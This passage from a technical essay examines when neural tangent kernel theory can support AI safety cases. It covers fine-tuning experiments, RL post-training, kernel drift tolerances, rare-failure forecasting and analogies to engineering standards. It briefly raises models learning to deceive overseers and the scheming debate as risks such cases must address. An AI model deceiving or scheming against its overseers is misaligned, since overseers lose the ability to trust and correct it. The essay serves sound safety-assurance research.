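| Order of task difficulty | Scores on tasks that the kernel can rank | Yes, but both regimes often predict the same order |
| The kernel's prediction for each input | The training data, the architecture and numerical outputs | Yes, for small models with public training data |

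Some query experiments resemble these tests but can't replace them. Asking a language model the same question many times shows the randomness in how it picks words, not the effect of random initial weights. A model that solves a parity task from examples in its prompt does so with fixed weights, so its success is no evidence about how training changed them. The small and large models that a company sells usually differ in data and settings as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scale. If the company lets customers fine-tune a model, an evaluator can run the parity test, but the result applies only to fine-tuning.

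The last test in the table is the strongest. For a model trained with squared loss, the infinite-width formulas give a mean and a standard deviation for the output at any input. If they give a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05 but the model returns 0.9, the output is 14 standard deviations from the mean, and the kernel theory does not describe the model at that input. This test is impractical for a large language model because the training data is usually secret and the kernel would be far too big to compute.

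An evaluator who can only query a model cannot establish that it trained in the regime a theory assumes, but they can still test the conclusion that the safety case draws from that premise. If the case claims that an output never exceeds some bound, one input that produces a larger output refutes the claim, whatever regime the model trained in.

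## Pretraining, fine-tuning and later stages need separate checks

A deployed language model is usually trained in several stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and teaches the model to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' requests. Later stages train the model on rewards or on people's preferences between answers. Each stage has its own starting weights, data, loss and learning rate, so a theory of training can fail for one stage and hold for the next.

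*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) states that features change in the practical pretraining of large models, contrary to the kernel theory. The theory is more likely to apply to fine-tuning, which starts from learned features and may need to change them only slightly. If the kernel stays fixed during fine-tuning, and fine-tuning uses the squared loss and runs to convergence, the NTK formula still applies, with the pretrained model in place of the untrained network and the fine-tuning data as the training set.

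The kernel theory then covers only what fine-tuning adds to the pretrained model. If the gradient at some input is nearly perpendicular to the gradients at all the fine-tuning examples, the model responds to that input almost as it did before fine-tuning. For example, if a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse dangerous requests, its behaviour on requests unlike the training examples would still depend on pretraining, even if the fine-tuning was perfectly lazy.

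### A check on 14 language tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel. They used RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights that fills in blanks in text, and 14 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they drew five small training sets, with 16 or 64 examples per class. Their definition of kernel behavior has two conditions:

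- Linearization: the first-order Taylor expansion describes the change in the model's outputs.
- Fixed features: the gradient at each input stays about the same as before fine-tuning.

They first ran a simpler test of whether kernel regression with the pretrained model's NTK could do at least 90% as well as fine-tuning. It could on 12 of the 14 tasks. Passing this test is necessary for kernel behavior but does not establish it, because the pretrained gradients may contain enough information to solve a task even if fine-tuning works differently. Eight of the 12 tasks also met the two conditions.

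To test linearization, they put the fine-tuned weights into the Taylor expansion around the pretrained weights and measured the resulting accuracy. To pass, the expansion had to achieve at least half of the accuracy improvement from fine-tuning. The table gives the accuracies for five tasks after fine-tuning with Adam on 64 examples per class.

| Task | Pretrained | Linearized | Fine-tuned | Share of improvement kept |
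|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: sentiment, two classes | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
| SST-5: sentiment, five classes | 32.6% | 42.9% | 48.5% | 65% |
| QNLI: does the sentence answer the question? | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
| SNLI: the same question, other data | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

To test whether the features stayed fixed, they compared the kernel before and after fine-tuning and required the average relative change of its entries to be below 2. This limit is very loose. In the earlier example with two inputs, flipping the signs of the off-diagonal entries gives two of the four entries a relative change of 2 and leaves the others unchanged, so the average is 1. That kernel would pass, although it reverses the prediction at the second input. The measured changes also do not separate the successes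 from the failures. With SGD and 64 examples per class, the average change was 0.66 on SST-2, which showed kernel behavior, and 0.75 on SNLI, which did not.

Malladi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand for ease of presentation, and they urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. A safety case that cites "8 out of 14" without the thresholds would omit that warning.

### What the prompt changes

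The result depends on how the experimenters present the task. In standard fine-tuning, they add a new output layer for the classes. In prompt-based fine-tuning, they add a phrase such as "It was" and a blank to the end of a review, and the model's existing output layer compares "great" with "terrible" as the missing word. On SST-2 with 64 examples per class, SGD fine-tuning beat the kernel by 7.9 percentage points without a prompt and by 0.5 with one. A poor prompt also widened the gap. With 16 examples per class and only a blank after the review, fine-tuning reached 88.1% accuracy and the kernel 78.3%.

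Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem. A good prompt turns the task into a case of what the model already learned in pretraining, so its initial error is small and the weights barely have to move. They assume that this error signal shrinks to zero as the pretrained model gets wider, and prove that both conditions for kernel behavior then hold. To check whether the assumption was plausible, they compared RoBERTa-base with the wider RoBERTa-large on nine tasks. The average error signal fell on four tasks, stayed the same on two and rose on three. These results give the assumption little support, though the comparison is hard to interpret because RoBERTa-large is also deeper.

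Five tasks consistently lacked kernel behavior: TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. For TREC, which sorts questions by type, the prompt is only a blank and a colon. For MNLI and SNLI, placing "Maybe" between two sentences produces ungrammatical text. They are less sure about the tasks that compare sentences, where the pretrained model's accuracy does not predict whether the kernel will work.

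The kernel solved a sixth task, the news-topic dataset AG News, but fine-tuning on it with Adam did not show kernel behavior. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have kept training lazy, but that tuning for the best accuracy led to a larger one. The same model and data can therefore fall inside or outside the kernel regime, depending on the learning rate the developer chooses.

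The small training sets probably also helped the kernel match fine-tuning. On MRPC, a paraphrase task that is not among the six exceptions, the kernel trailed SGD fine-tuning by 0.5 points with 16 examples per class, 3.6 with 64 and 8.5 with 512. Commercial fine-tuning often uses far more data, and the experiments cover only one model that fills in blanks. The experiments show that a kernel can describe fine-tuning well, but each new combination of model, task and prompt still needs its own measurement.

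### Early Adam training has its own kernel

The ordinary NTK describes gradient descent, so Malladi and colleagues derived another kernel for Adam. Early in training and with a small learning rate, Adam moves each weight by about the same amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Replacing the training example's gradient with its signs gives

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′))

where x′ is the training example and x is the input whose output changes. Unlike the NTK, this kernel is not symmetric. Suppose a model has two weights, with gradients (4, 1) at input A and (2, −6) at input B. The NTK between them is 8 − 6 = 2 in both directions. With the sign kernel, training on B moves the output at A by 4 − 1 = 3 units, whereas training on A moves the output at B by 2 − 6 = −4 units. The two optimizers can therefore push the same output in opposite directions, and a check that uses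 the ordinary NTK for a model trained with Adam may get even the direction of an effect wrong.

The theoretically correct sign kernel is asymmetric, which also makes the regression harder to solve. On TREC with 64 examples per class, this kernel reached only 21.0%, compared with 82.0% for a symmetric version and 92.6% for Adam. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the low score comes from the unusual solver the asymmetric kernel requires.

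The sign kernel does not extend to Adam training in general. Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Littwin and Yang, who also wrote *Tensor Programs IVb*, that no kernel can describe Adam throughout training when batches are large. One obstacle is that a kernel formula requires the update to be a sum of contributions from individual examples, and taking the sign of the total does not give such a sum. If one example pushes a weight by +3 and another by −1, the sign of the total is +1, but the separate signs add to 0. Even in the fixed-feature limit that *Tensor Programs IVb* derives for Adam, the equation for the outputs is nonlinear, so kernel regression does not solve it. So fixed features alone would not justify using the kernel formula for a model trained with Adam over many steps.

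### Keeping fine-tuning inside the regime by design

A developer can also try to make the regime premise true. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty to the loss that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values:

loss + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

A larger λ means a stronger pull. Let E be the pretrained model's error on the fine-tuning data, and let L limit how fast its outputs change as the weights move. For the squared loss and a constant penalty, they prove that after training time t

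‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LE (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

Without the penalty, this bound grows in proportion to t. With it, the bound never exceeds 2LE/λ, however long training lasts. They then bound the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of its linearized twin:

gap ≤ 2L²E (4L′E/λ + 1) (t − (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ)

L′ limits how fast the gradient changes. As λ approaches zero, this bound grows with t², like the earlier bound by Chizat and colleagues. With a penalty, it eventually grows in proportion to t. As λ increases, the bound approaches 2L²Et rather than zero because of the "+1". Rahimi Afzal and colleagues call the penalized training equivalent to learning with the NTK, but this bound does not establish that.

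The experiments used RoBERTa-base with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. The two tasks were SST-2 and CoLA. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Penalty λ | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 3.33 | 93.0% |
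| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The strongest penalty reduced the gap by 28% on CoLA and 39% on SST-2, but lowered accuracy by 5.1 and 2.3 points. On SST-2, a weak penalty made the gap larger, even though the weights stayed closer to their starting values. A penalty of 10 barely lowered accuracy, but most of the gap remained. The gap may also have shrunk partly because the model learned less, leaving less change to approximate, so the relative gap would be more informative.

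The bound does not cover cross-entropy, the AdamW optimizer (a variant of Adam) or a penalty that switches on and off for individual weights, and the experiments used all three. A safety case could still use this method, because the developer can set the penalty before training and measure the gap afterwards, but it would have to rely on the measured gap rather than the bound.

Training the output layer before fine-tuning the whole model is another way to limit feature change. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, observed that this makes the output layer's weights larger as well as more accurate. If those weights double, the same change in the features changes the output twice as much, so the features need to move only half as far. Scaling up a whole network's output makes its training lazy in a similar way. Their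 analysis assumes that fine-tuning is in the kernel regime, so it explains how to reduce feature change within that regime but does not show that a given model is in it.

A paper can also adopt the premise by citing earlier work. Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, derive a better starting point for LoRA by assuming that the linearization holds. They support this assumption by citing experiments on pretrained language models, including those of Malladi and colleagues. Their method trains faster and performs better than other versions of LoRA, but a method can work well even if the approximation behind it is poor. Anyone who relies on their theory in a safety argument needs to check the original measurements, which covered small training sets and included several failures.

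### Reinforcement learning and safety training

Developers often use reinforcement learning to make models follow instructions, reason better or refuse harmful requests. The model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The original NTK theorems assume a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the answers the model learns from change as the model changes. The final model is therefore not the solution of a single kernel regression, even if the kernel stays constant. Methods that train on a fixed set of preferences avoid this particular problem.

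*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) applies the empirical neural tangent kernel to reinforcement learning but recomputes it at every step. The paper splits the kernel into a part that depends on the similarity of the last-layer features and a part that depends on their gradients. In Pythia-2.8B, features from different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.61. When all the similarities are positive, the first part raises the probability of a rewarded token more than that of any other token, even in unrelated contexts. The paper uses this to explain why models become more confident and their answers less varied during reinforcement learning. The formula for the effect of a single step holds approximately for any differentiable model if the step is small, so its success is not evidence that the kernel stays fixed over thousands of steps.

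Measurements of the weights seem at first to fit a lazy account better. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had changed by no more than 0.00001, including 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained for over 8,000 steps. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% of the weights had changed that little. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to produce.

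The number format accounts for some of the unchanged weights. The models store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.01 can take values only about 0.00006 apart, so smaller changes disappear when the developer saves the model. But supervised fine-tuning goes through the same rounding, so the difference between the two stages needs another explanation.

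Even if most weights had not changed at all, that would not show that training was lazy. Suppose a model has 100 weights and its output is the product of two of them. If training raises both from 0.1 to 1, the output goes from 0.01 to 1, but the linearization around the starting weights gives only 0.19. The model is far outside the lazy regime although 98% of its weights never moved. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates to the weight matrices had nearly full rank, so they were not confined to a few directions.

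A third study, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), suggests that reinforcement learning can greatly raise accuracy through a narrow change in behaviour. The base model solved 41.7% of the problems, and the same model solved 75.1% after reinforcement learning. The base model solved 77.7% when it continued an opening written by the trained model, while the trained model solved 43.7% when it continued an opening written by the base model. At the start of the response, the effect of the weight update was concentrated in a few directions.

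This pattern could occur in either regime. A small, nearly linear change in the scores for the first few words could redirect the whole answer, but so could a large change in the features the model uses at that point. The three studies don't show which regime reinforcement learning is in. A direct test would measure the linearization error between the checkpoints before and after this stage. If safety training is a separate stage, it needs the same test with its own starting checkpoint.

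### The kernel of a finished model as a source of hypotheses

Some researchers use the empirical NTK of a finished network without assuming that the kernel stayed fixed during training. The empirical NTK hypothesis is that kernel regression with the final kernel approximates the function the network learned, even outside the lazy regime. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) instead tests whether the kernel's leading eigenvectors correspond to features the network uses. Lin states that the networks studied are not lazy and that the work extrapolates the theory far beyond its range.

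The first test used a small network that had learned addition modulo 29. Earlier research had worked out which periodic functions such a network computes, so Lin could check the kernel against a known answer. The eigenvalues dropped sharply twice, each time after a block of 56 eigenvectors. The first block matched the periodic functions of the two separate inputs, and the second matched those of their sum and difference. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the second block scored 26.53 for the functions of the sum, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors. This match grew during training, fastest around the time the network began to generalize. The first block already matched its functions before training because of how the network receives its inputs, so that match is not evidence of learning.

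Lin then examined Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million weights, using 1,024 short passages from simple stories. Lin tested whether the kernel eigenvectors could identify grammatical features of the model's next word, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense, and compared them with principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The score for each direction was the chance that it ranked a random passage with the feature above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The best kernel eigenvector scored higher than the best principal component on 13 of 14 features, including nouns (0.994 to 0.964), but lower on third-person forms (0.841 to 0.859).

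Here the theory only suggests where to look, and the evidence comes from the comparison with known features, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a regime premise. The results are only correlations, because Lin did not change the model along these directions to see whether its behaviour also changed. Finding a direction that tracks deception would give investigators something to test, but failing to find one among the leading eigenvectors would not show that the model lacks such a feature.

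### Matching a safety claim to a stage

A safety argument that uses a theory of training should name the stage it concerns and the weights that stage started from. The table applies this to the fixed-kernel theory.

| Safety claim | Stage and starting weights | Evidence on the regime premise |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining is unlikely to produce a harmful goal | Pretraining, from random weights | Mostly against it, because features change |
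| Fine-tuning on these examples will leave other answers alone | Supervised fine-tuning, from the pretrained model | Favourable on some small tasks with good prompts |
| Safety training removed a behaviour | Preference or reward training, from the model before that stage | Unsettled |
| Rewards will not teach the model to deceive its overseers | Reinforcement learning, from the fine-tuned model | Unsettled, and the dataset is not fixed |
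| Customers cannot remove the safeguards by fine-tuning | The customer's fine-tuning, from the released model | Depends on data and settings that the customer chooses |

The dispute over scheming also depends on the stage of training. The NNGP gives the volumes of functions under random initial weights, so it could be a guide to pretraining at most. If a model acquires long-term goals only when developers reward it for completing tasks, the relevant volumes are those around the weights at the start of reinforcement learning, which the NNGP does not give.

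Some claims span more than one stage. An argument that the finished model will never give a certain answer depends on both what pretraining produced and what later training changed. To check it, a developer needs the weights from every boundary between stages. If the developer has only the random initial weights and the final ones, a large linearization error between them could come entirely from pretraining, and the developer couldn't tell whether the later stages were lazy.

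## Deciding how much departure from the regime the argument can bear

A check at the right stage of training produces a number, such as a kernel drift of 3%. Whether 3% is small enough depends on the argument, because the same drift can invalidate one conclusion without affecting another. The checker therefore has to know the argument's tolerance, which is the largest departure from the regime at which the safety conclusion still follows. For an argument based on kernel regression, the checker finds the tolerance by calculating how much an error in the kernel changes the predicted output.

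### A 3.4% drift that reverses a decision

Suppose a network has two training inputs, A with the label +1 and B with the label −1. The labels might mean "comply" and "refuse". Their kernel K has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), so A and B look very similar to the network. A test input has kernel values of 0.52 with A, 0.48 with B and 1 with itself. If the outputs start at zero, kernel regression predicts

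f(x) = k · α, with α = K⁻¹Y

where k holds the test input's values with A and B, and α holds the weight of each training input. Here α is (10, −10), so the prediction is 5.2 − 4.8 = +0.4. Now suppose that the two values change places during training, to 0.48 and 0.52. The prediction becomes −0.4, and the decision flips.

The kernel has changed little by the usual measures. Two values changed by 0.04, and each appears twice in the symmetric table for the three inputs, so the change has a Frobenius norm of 0.08. The whole table has a norm of 2.37, so the relative change is about 3.4%. The kernel distance is only 0.0006.

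The cause is a small eigenvalue. K has an eigenvalue of 1.9 for what A and B have in common and 0.1 for the difference between them. Because the labels are opposite, the regression can fit them only by using the difference, which requires dividing by 0.1. This magnifies the difference and any error in it tenfold.

Small eigenvalues arise when training inputs lie close together. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) proves that, in a wide enough ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs of length 1, the smallest eigenvalue is very likely to be at most a constant times the distance between the two closest training inputs. For n inputs spread at random over an ordinary sphere, this upper limit falls as 1/n, so adding data can lower the tolerance. Developers may include close pairs in safety training on purpose,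 such as requests that differ by one word but need opposite answers, to teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

A prediction that uses only the large eigenvalue can tolerate much more drift. If B also has the label +1, α is about (0.53, 0.53) and the prediction is 0.53. Exchanging the two kernel values now leaves the prediction unchanged. Even if they fell to 0.1 and 0.2, a relative kernel change of 30%, the prediction would still be positive, at 0.16. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for kernel regression in general: for a given error in the kernel, predictions on new data are better when the targets line up with the eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues.

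### From kernel error to tolerance

Let δk be the change in the test input's kernel values and δK the change in the table for the training inputs. The prediction then changes by exactly

α · δk − β · (δK α)

where β is K⁻¹k computed with the changed kernel. The size of this change is at most

‖α‖ (‖δk‖ + ‖β‖ ‖δK‖)

Errors in the training table can matter as much as errors in the test input's values. If the similarity of A and B rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and nothing else changes, the relative kernel change is 3.0%, but the smallest eigenvalue halves. If A and B have opposite labels, the prediction doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

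The margin is how far the prediction can move before the conclusion fails. When the training table stays fixed, the conclusion holds as long as ‖δk‖ is below the margin divided by ‖α‖. For the claim that the output is positive, the margin is 0.4 and ‖α‖ is 14.1, so ‖δk‖ can reach 0.028, or 1.7% of the whole kernel. The tolerance table covers several conclusions about the same test input, assuming that only its kernel values with A and B change.

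| Labels of A and B | Conclusion | Prediction | Largest relative kernel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | The output is positive | 0.4 | 1.7% |
| +1 and −1 | The output is below 1 | 0.4 | 2.5% |
| +1 and −1 | The output is between −5 and 5 | 0.4 | No limit |
| +1 and +1 | The output is positive | 0.53 | 42% |

The claim that the output stays between −5 and 5 holds for any valid choice of the test input's kernel values with A and B, as long as its kernel value with itself is 1. A kernel's values constrain one another, which keeps the prediction's magnitude at or below √20, or about 4.5.

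A checker who does not know α can use a worst-case bound. Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, proved one for kernel ridge regression, which adds a constant r to the diagonal of K before inverting it. With n training inputs and kernel values of at most κ, the prediction changes by at most

(‖Y‖ / r) ‖δk‖ + (√n κ ‖Y‖ / r²) ‖δK‖

Without a ridge, the smallest eigenvalue replaces r. In the sign-flip example, the first term is then 0.8, exactly the change from +0.4 to −0.4. When both labels are +1, however, the same bound gives a tolerance of 2.2% instead of 42%, because it assumes that the labels depend on the smallest eigenvalue. A sound argument can therefore fail the worst-case test.

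A ridge makes predictions more stable. In an experiment in *Topological Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026), the effect of disturbing the kernel on predictions shrank roughly in proportion to 1/r. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that a stronger ridge corresponds loosely to fewer steps of gradient descent, so stopping training early may give a network some of the same stability. But a ridge does not prevent the sign flip. With r = 0.1, the two predictions shrink to +0.2 and −0.2, and the decision flips at the same point as before. In this example, the ridge raises the tolerance only for claims about the size of the output, not its sign.

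These formulas compare two fixed kernels, but a network in the rich regime has a different kernel at every step, and the function it learns need not match kernel regression with either the first kernel or the last. Arora and colleagues proved a bound that covers all of training. It requires that the training kernel never differ from the fixed one by more than half of the smallest eigenvalue, or 0.05 in the example. A kernel can move away and come back, so the checker needs the largest drift across all the checkpoints. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so it shows how the tolerance shrinks with the smallest eigenvalue but does not give a percentage. A percentage from the fixed-kernel formulas is an estimate, which the developer can test by training small networks and comparing the predicted changes in output with the real ones.

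The checker should write the tolerance down before measuring the drift. This turns the vague assumption that the drift is negligible into a claim that a measurement can refute.

### Why averages hide the inputs that matter

Relative kernel change is computed over all pairs of inputs together, so it can hide a large change at one input. In a kernel over 1,000 inputs whose rows have similar norms, if one input's kernel values changed by 100% and all the others stayed the same, the relative change would be only about 4.5%. With 100,000 inputs, it would be about 0.45%. A safety claim about rare inputs therefore needs a separate calculation for each input, dividing the change in its kernel values by the tolerance for that input. The largest of these ratios matters more than the average.

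A random sample may also contain none of the inputs that matter. If 1,000 random inputs all stay within tolerance, up to 0.3% of all inputs could still lie outside it (at 95% confidence). For a model that answers a million requests a day, that could mean 3,000 of them. Showing by random sampling that the share is below one in a billion would take about three billion inputs.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures in a large set of queries from a much smaller sample. For each query in the sample, they estimated the probability p that the model's answer would show an unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Because much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest p, they converted p to a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest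 scores to the logarithm of the share of queries at or above each score. Extending this line predicts the highest p in the larger set.

Jones and colleagues compared this method, which is based on the highest scores, with one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The bell-curve method underestimated the worst query's probability in 72% of forecasts, compared with 34% for the highest-scores method. The highest-scores method's typical error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the bell curve. The forecasts also depend on test queries and real queries coming from the same distribution. A checker could apply the same idea to drift by studying the ten inputs closest to their tolerance or furthest beyond it. Jones and colleagues did not study drift, so the checker would first have to confirm that it follows a similar pattern.

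Another approach, multilevel splitting, moves towards a rare event in steps. It starts with a random sample, keeps the members closest to failure, makes new variants of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold each time. If a tenth of the sample passes each threshold, nine rounds reach events with a probability of one in a billion. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied the method to the last-layer activations of transformers with one, two and four layers to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's first choice, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Their program draws activations from a fitted approximation of their distribution, so a poor fit in the tail gives a wrong estimate.

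Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on how much each kind of error matters. Their method often did best when overestimates and underestimates mattered about equally. When underestimates mattered far more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. Underestimates usually do matter far more when the claim is about catastrophic harm, so someone checking such a claim should prefer a method that overstates the drift to one that understates it.

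A set of test inputs for a claim about rare behaviour should include:

- **A random sample of expected inputs.** Only this part can show how common a problem is.
- **Inputs with a small predicted margin.** These include inputs about equally similar to two training examples with opposite labels.
- **Inputs from a deliberate search.** Testers can look for requests that make the unwanted behaviour most likely, including requests that attackers might write.

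The search has to use the network's real outputs, because ranking inputs by predicted margin relies on the kernel theory being tested. For any input in the set, the real output is also better evidence than a tolerance calculation. The theory is needed for inputs that nobody will run, and results on the tested inputs are informative about the untested ones only if the two groups are similar.

### How other fields set the limit

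Engineers who work with gases face a similar question. A gas consists of separate molecules, but the usual equations of fluid flow treat it as continuous. The Knudsen number, Kn, shows when this is acceptable. It is the average distance a molecule travels between collisions divided by the size of the object or channel. In air at sea level that distance is about 70 nanometres, so a pipe one centimetre wide has a Knudsen number of about 0.000007. *Predicting continuum breakdown with deep neural networks* (2022) gives the usual bands:

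| Knudsen number | How the gas behaves |
|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | As a continuous fluid |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | As a fluid that slips along surfaces |
| 0.1 to 10 | In between |
| Above 10 | As separate molecules that rarely collide |

A local failure can go unnoticed when one number describes a whole flow, so engineers also calculate a local number from how sharply density, temperature or speed changes at each point. A common limit is 0.05. *Kinetic study of Reaction-Control-Jet Interference in Rarefied Hypersonic Crossflow* (2026) simulated a steering jet firing into a very fast, thin gas. Even in the case closest to a continuous fluid, the local number near the nozzle was 10 to 100 times the limit. With the jet off, it stayed below the limit almost everywhere.

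A high local number does not always matter. In *Control of deterministic breakdown to turbulence of hypersonic boundary layer* (2026), a different local measure, based on the size of the smallest eddies, reached 0.29 in a narrow region near a wall, while the number for the whole flow was about 0.002. The researchers still expected little effect on the turbulence statistics they wanted, because an earlier comparison at similar values had found such statistics essentially unchanged. An engineer who needed the exact conditions at the wall could not rely on that comparison.

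The analogy fails because deep learning has no agreed number of this kind. Gas engineers have a more fundamental theory, the Boltzmann equation, which holds on both sides of the boundary. The continuum equations follow from it when Kn is small, and simulations of individual molecules show how large the error is at other values. The nearest equivalent to Kn for neural networks is Geiger and colleagues' α√n (the output scale times the square root of the width), which has no universal crossover value. Malladi and colleagues and Wenger and colleagues used their limits for other purposes.

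V&V 40, a medical device standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018, helps engineers decide how much evidence a computer model needs. As *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* explains, they first state the decision they have to make and the model's exact role in it. They then assess the model risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence and how bad the result would be if the decision were wrong. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* shows how to combine these two factors in a five-by-five grid. The higher the model risk, the more rigorous the testing has to be. *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep*, for example, concludes that its wear model is credible for uses with low to medium model risk.

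How strictly to check a regime premise depends on how much the decision relies on the argument and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a developer uses a kernel argument to predict that a fine-tuned shop assistant will not offer refunds above a set limit, and a separate program blocks such refunds anyway. The decision relies little on the argument and a mistake would do little harm, so measuring drift on a few hundred inputs may be enough. If a kernel argument were the only reason to believe that a model will never help someone make a biological weapon, both the reliance and the potential harm would be high. The developer would then need to set a drift limit for each kind of dangerous request, measure drift throughout training, and search for rare failures.

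V&V 40 does not set a limit on kernel drift for each level of risk. It also relies on comparing the model with reality. A laboratory machine can reproduce the wear on a knee implant, but rare AI behaviour is harder to test. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that standards for car electronics and aircraft software define how much assurance work each level of risk requires. In 2025 it found no such standard for frontier AI, which left developers to decide how much work was enough.

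### How doubt about the regime limits confidence

Measurements on a sample of inputs leave some doubt about whether the system is within tolerance everywhere it needs to be. Suppose a checker gives a probability of 0.7 that it is, and a probability of 0.95 that the safety conclusion holds if it is. The argument then shows only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665.

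| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| Within tolerance, and the conclusion holds | 0.665 |
| Within tolerance, and the conclusion fails | 0.035 |
| Outside tolerance | 0.300 |

The argument does not cover the remaining 0.3 probability, where the system is outside the tolerance. The conclusion might hold in all of those cases or in none, so its total probability lies between 0.665 and 0.965. Other evidence can narrow this range. If separate tests supported a probability of 0.8 for the conclusion outside the tolerance, the total would be 0.665 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.905.

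Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the general formula for the probability of a catastrophe X when an argument A says that it is unlikely:

P(X) = P(X | A is sound) P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) P(A is flawed)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A kernel argument that gives a tiny probability of harm has the same weakness, because even a small chance that the system is outside the kernel regime can add more to the total than the calculated figure.

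Ord and colleagues call a theory adequate if it predicts the relevant features with the precision the question requires. By this standard, the probability of 0.7 depends on the particular conclusion as well as on the network. If the kernel's drift were probably about 3%, a checker could think it very likely that the drift is within tolerance for a claim that holds for drift up to 42%, and unlikely for a claim that holds only up to 1.7%. It would be a mistake to subtract the drift from 100% to get a level of confidence, since a drift of 3.4% was enough to reverse the decision about A and B.

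In this calculation, proving the conclusion for every system within tolerance would raise the guarantee from 0.665 to 0.7, while establishing that this system is within tolerance would raise it to 0.95. Most safety cases contain more than two steps, and the confidence required in each step rises quickly with the number of steps. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examined a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold. Reaching 95% confidence in the whole fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole fragment would be only about 70% if the components were independent.

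A second argument for the same conclusion can help if it relies on a different premise. If each premise has a 0.3 probability of being false, independently of the other, the probability that both are false is 0.09. But if both arguments need the kernel to stay fixed, they both fail when it changes, so the probability of losing both is still 0.3.

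## What to do when the system is outside the regime

When a measured departure from the regime exceeds the tolerance, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. The developer can narrow the claim, use a theory that covers the system, look for a conclusion that several theories share, or keep the argument only as a hypothesis to test. The developer can also retrain the network with a penalty that keeps it in the lazy regime, but this produces a different system that needs a new check.

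### Narrow the claim

Narrowing the claim takes the least work because the developer can often reuse existing measurements. The new claim could be about an output's size instead of its sign, or cover fine-tuning but not pretraining. In the layer-norm example, it could cover one trained network instead of every network trained the same way.

A narrower claim still has to be useful. Suppose a check fails on 9 of 150 requests in other languages and on none in English. The developer could restrict the claim to English, but the safety case would then need another safeguard for requests in other languages. Because the developer chose this restriction after seeing the results, they also have to test it on new English requests, since with enough ways of dividing up the inputs, some group will pass by luck.

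### Would a better optimizer repair the kernel theory?

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that the optimizer is at least partly responsible for the NTK's poor accuracy, which people usually blame on the kernel's fixed features. If so, a developer might be able to keep the fixed kernel and change only the part of the theory that describes the optimizer.

Sernau argues that an infinitely wide random layer already contains every possible feature, so the final layer can give useful features more weight and the rest less. Sernau proves that any change to the features is equivalent to some change to the final layer's weights.

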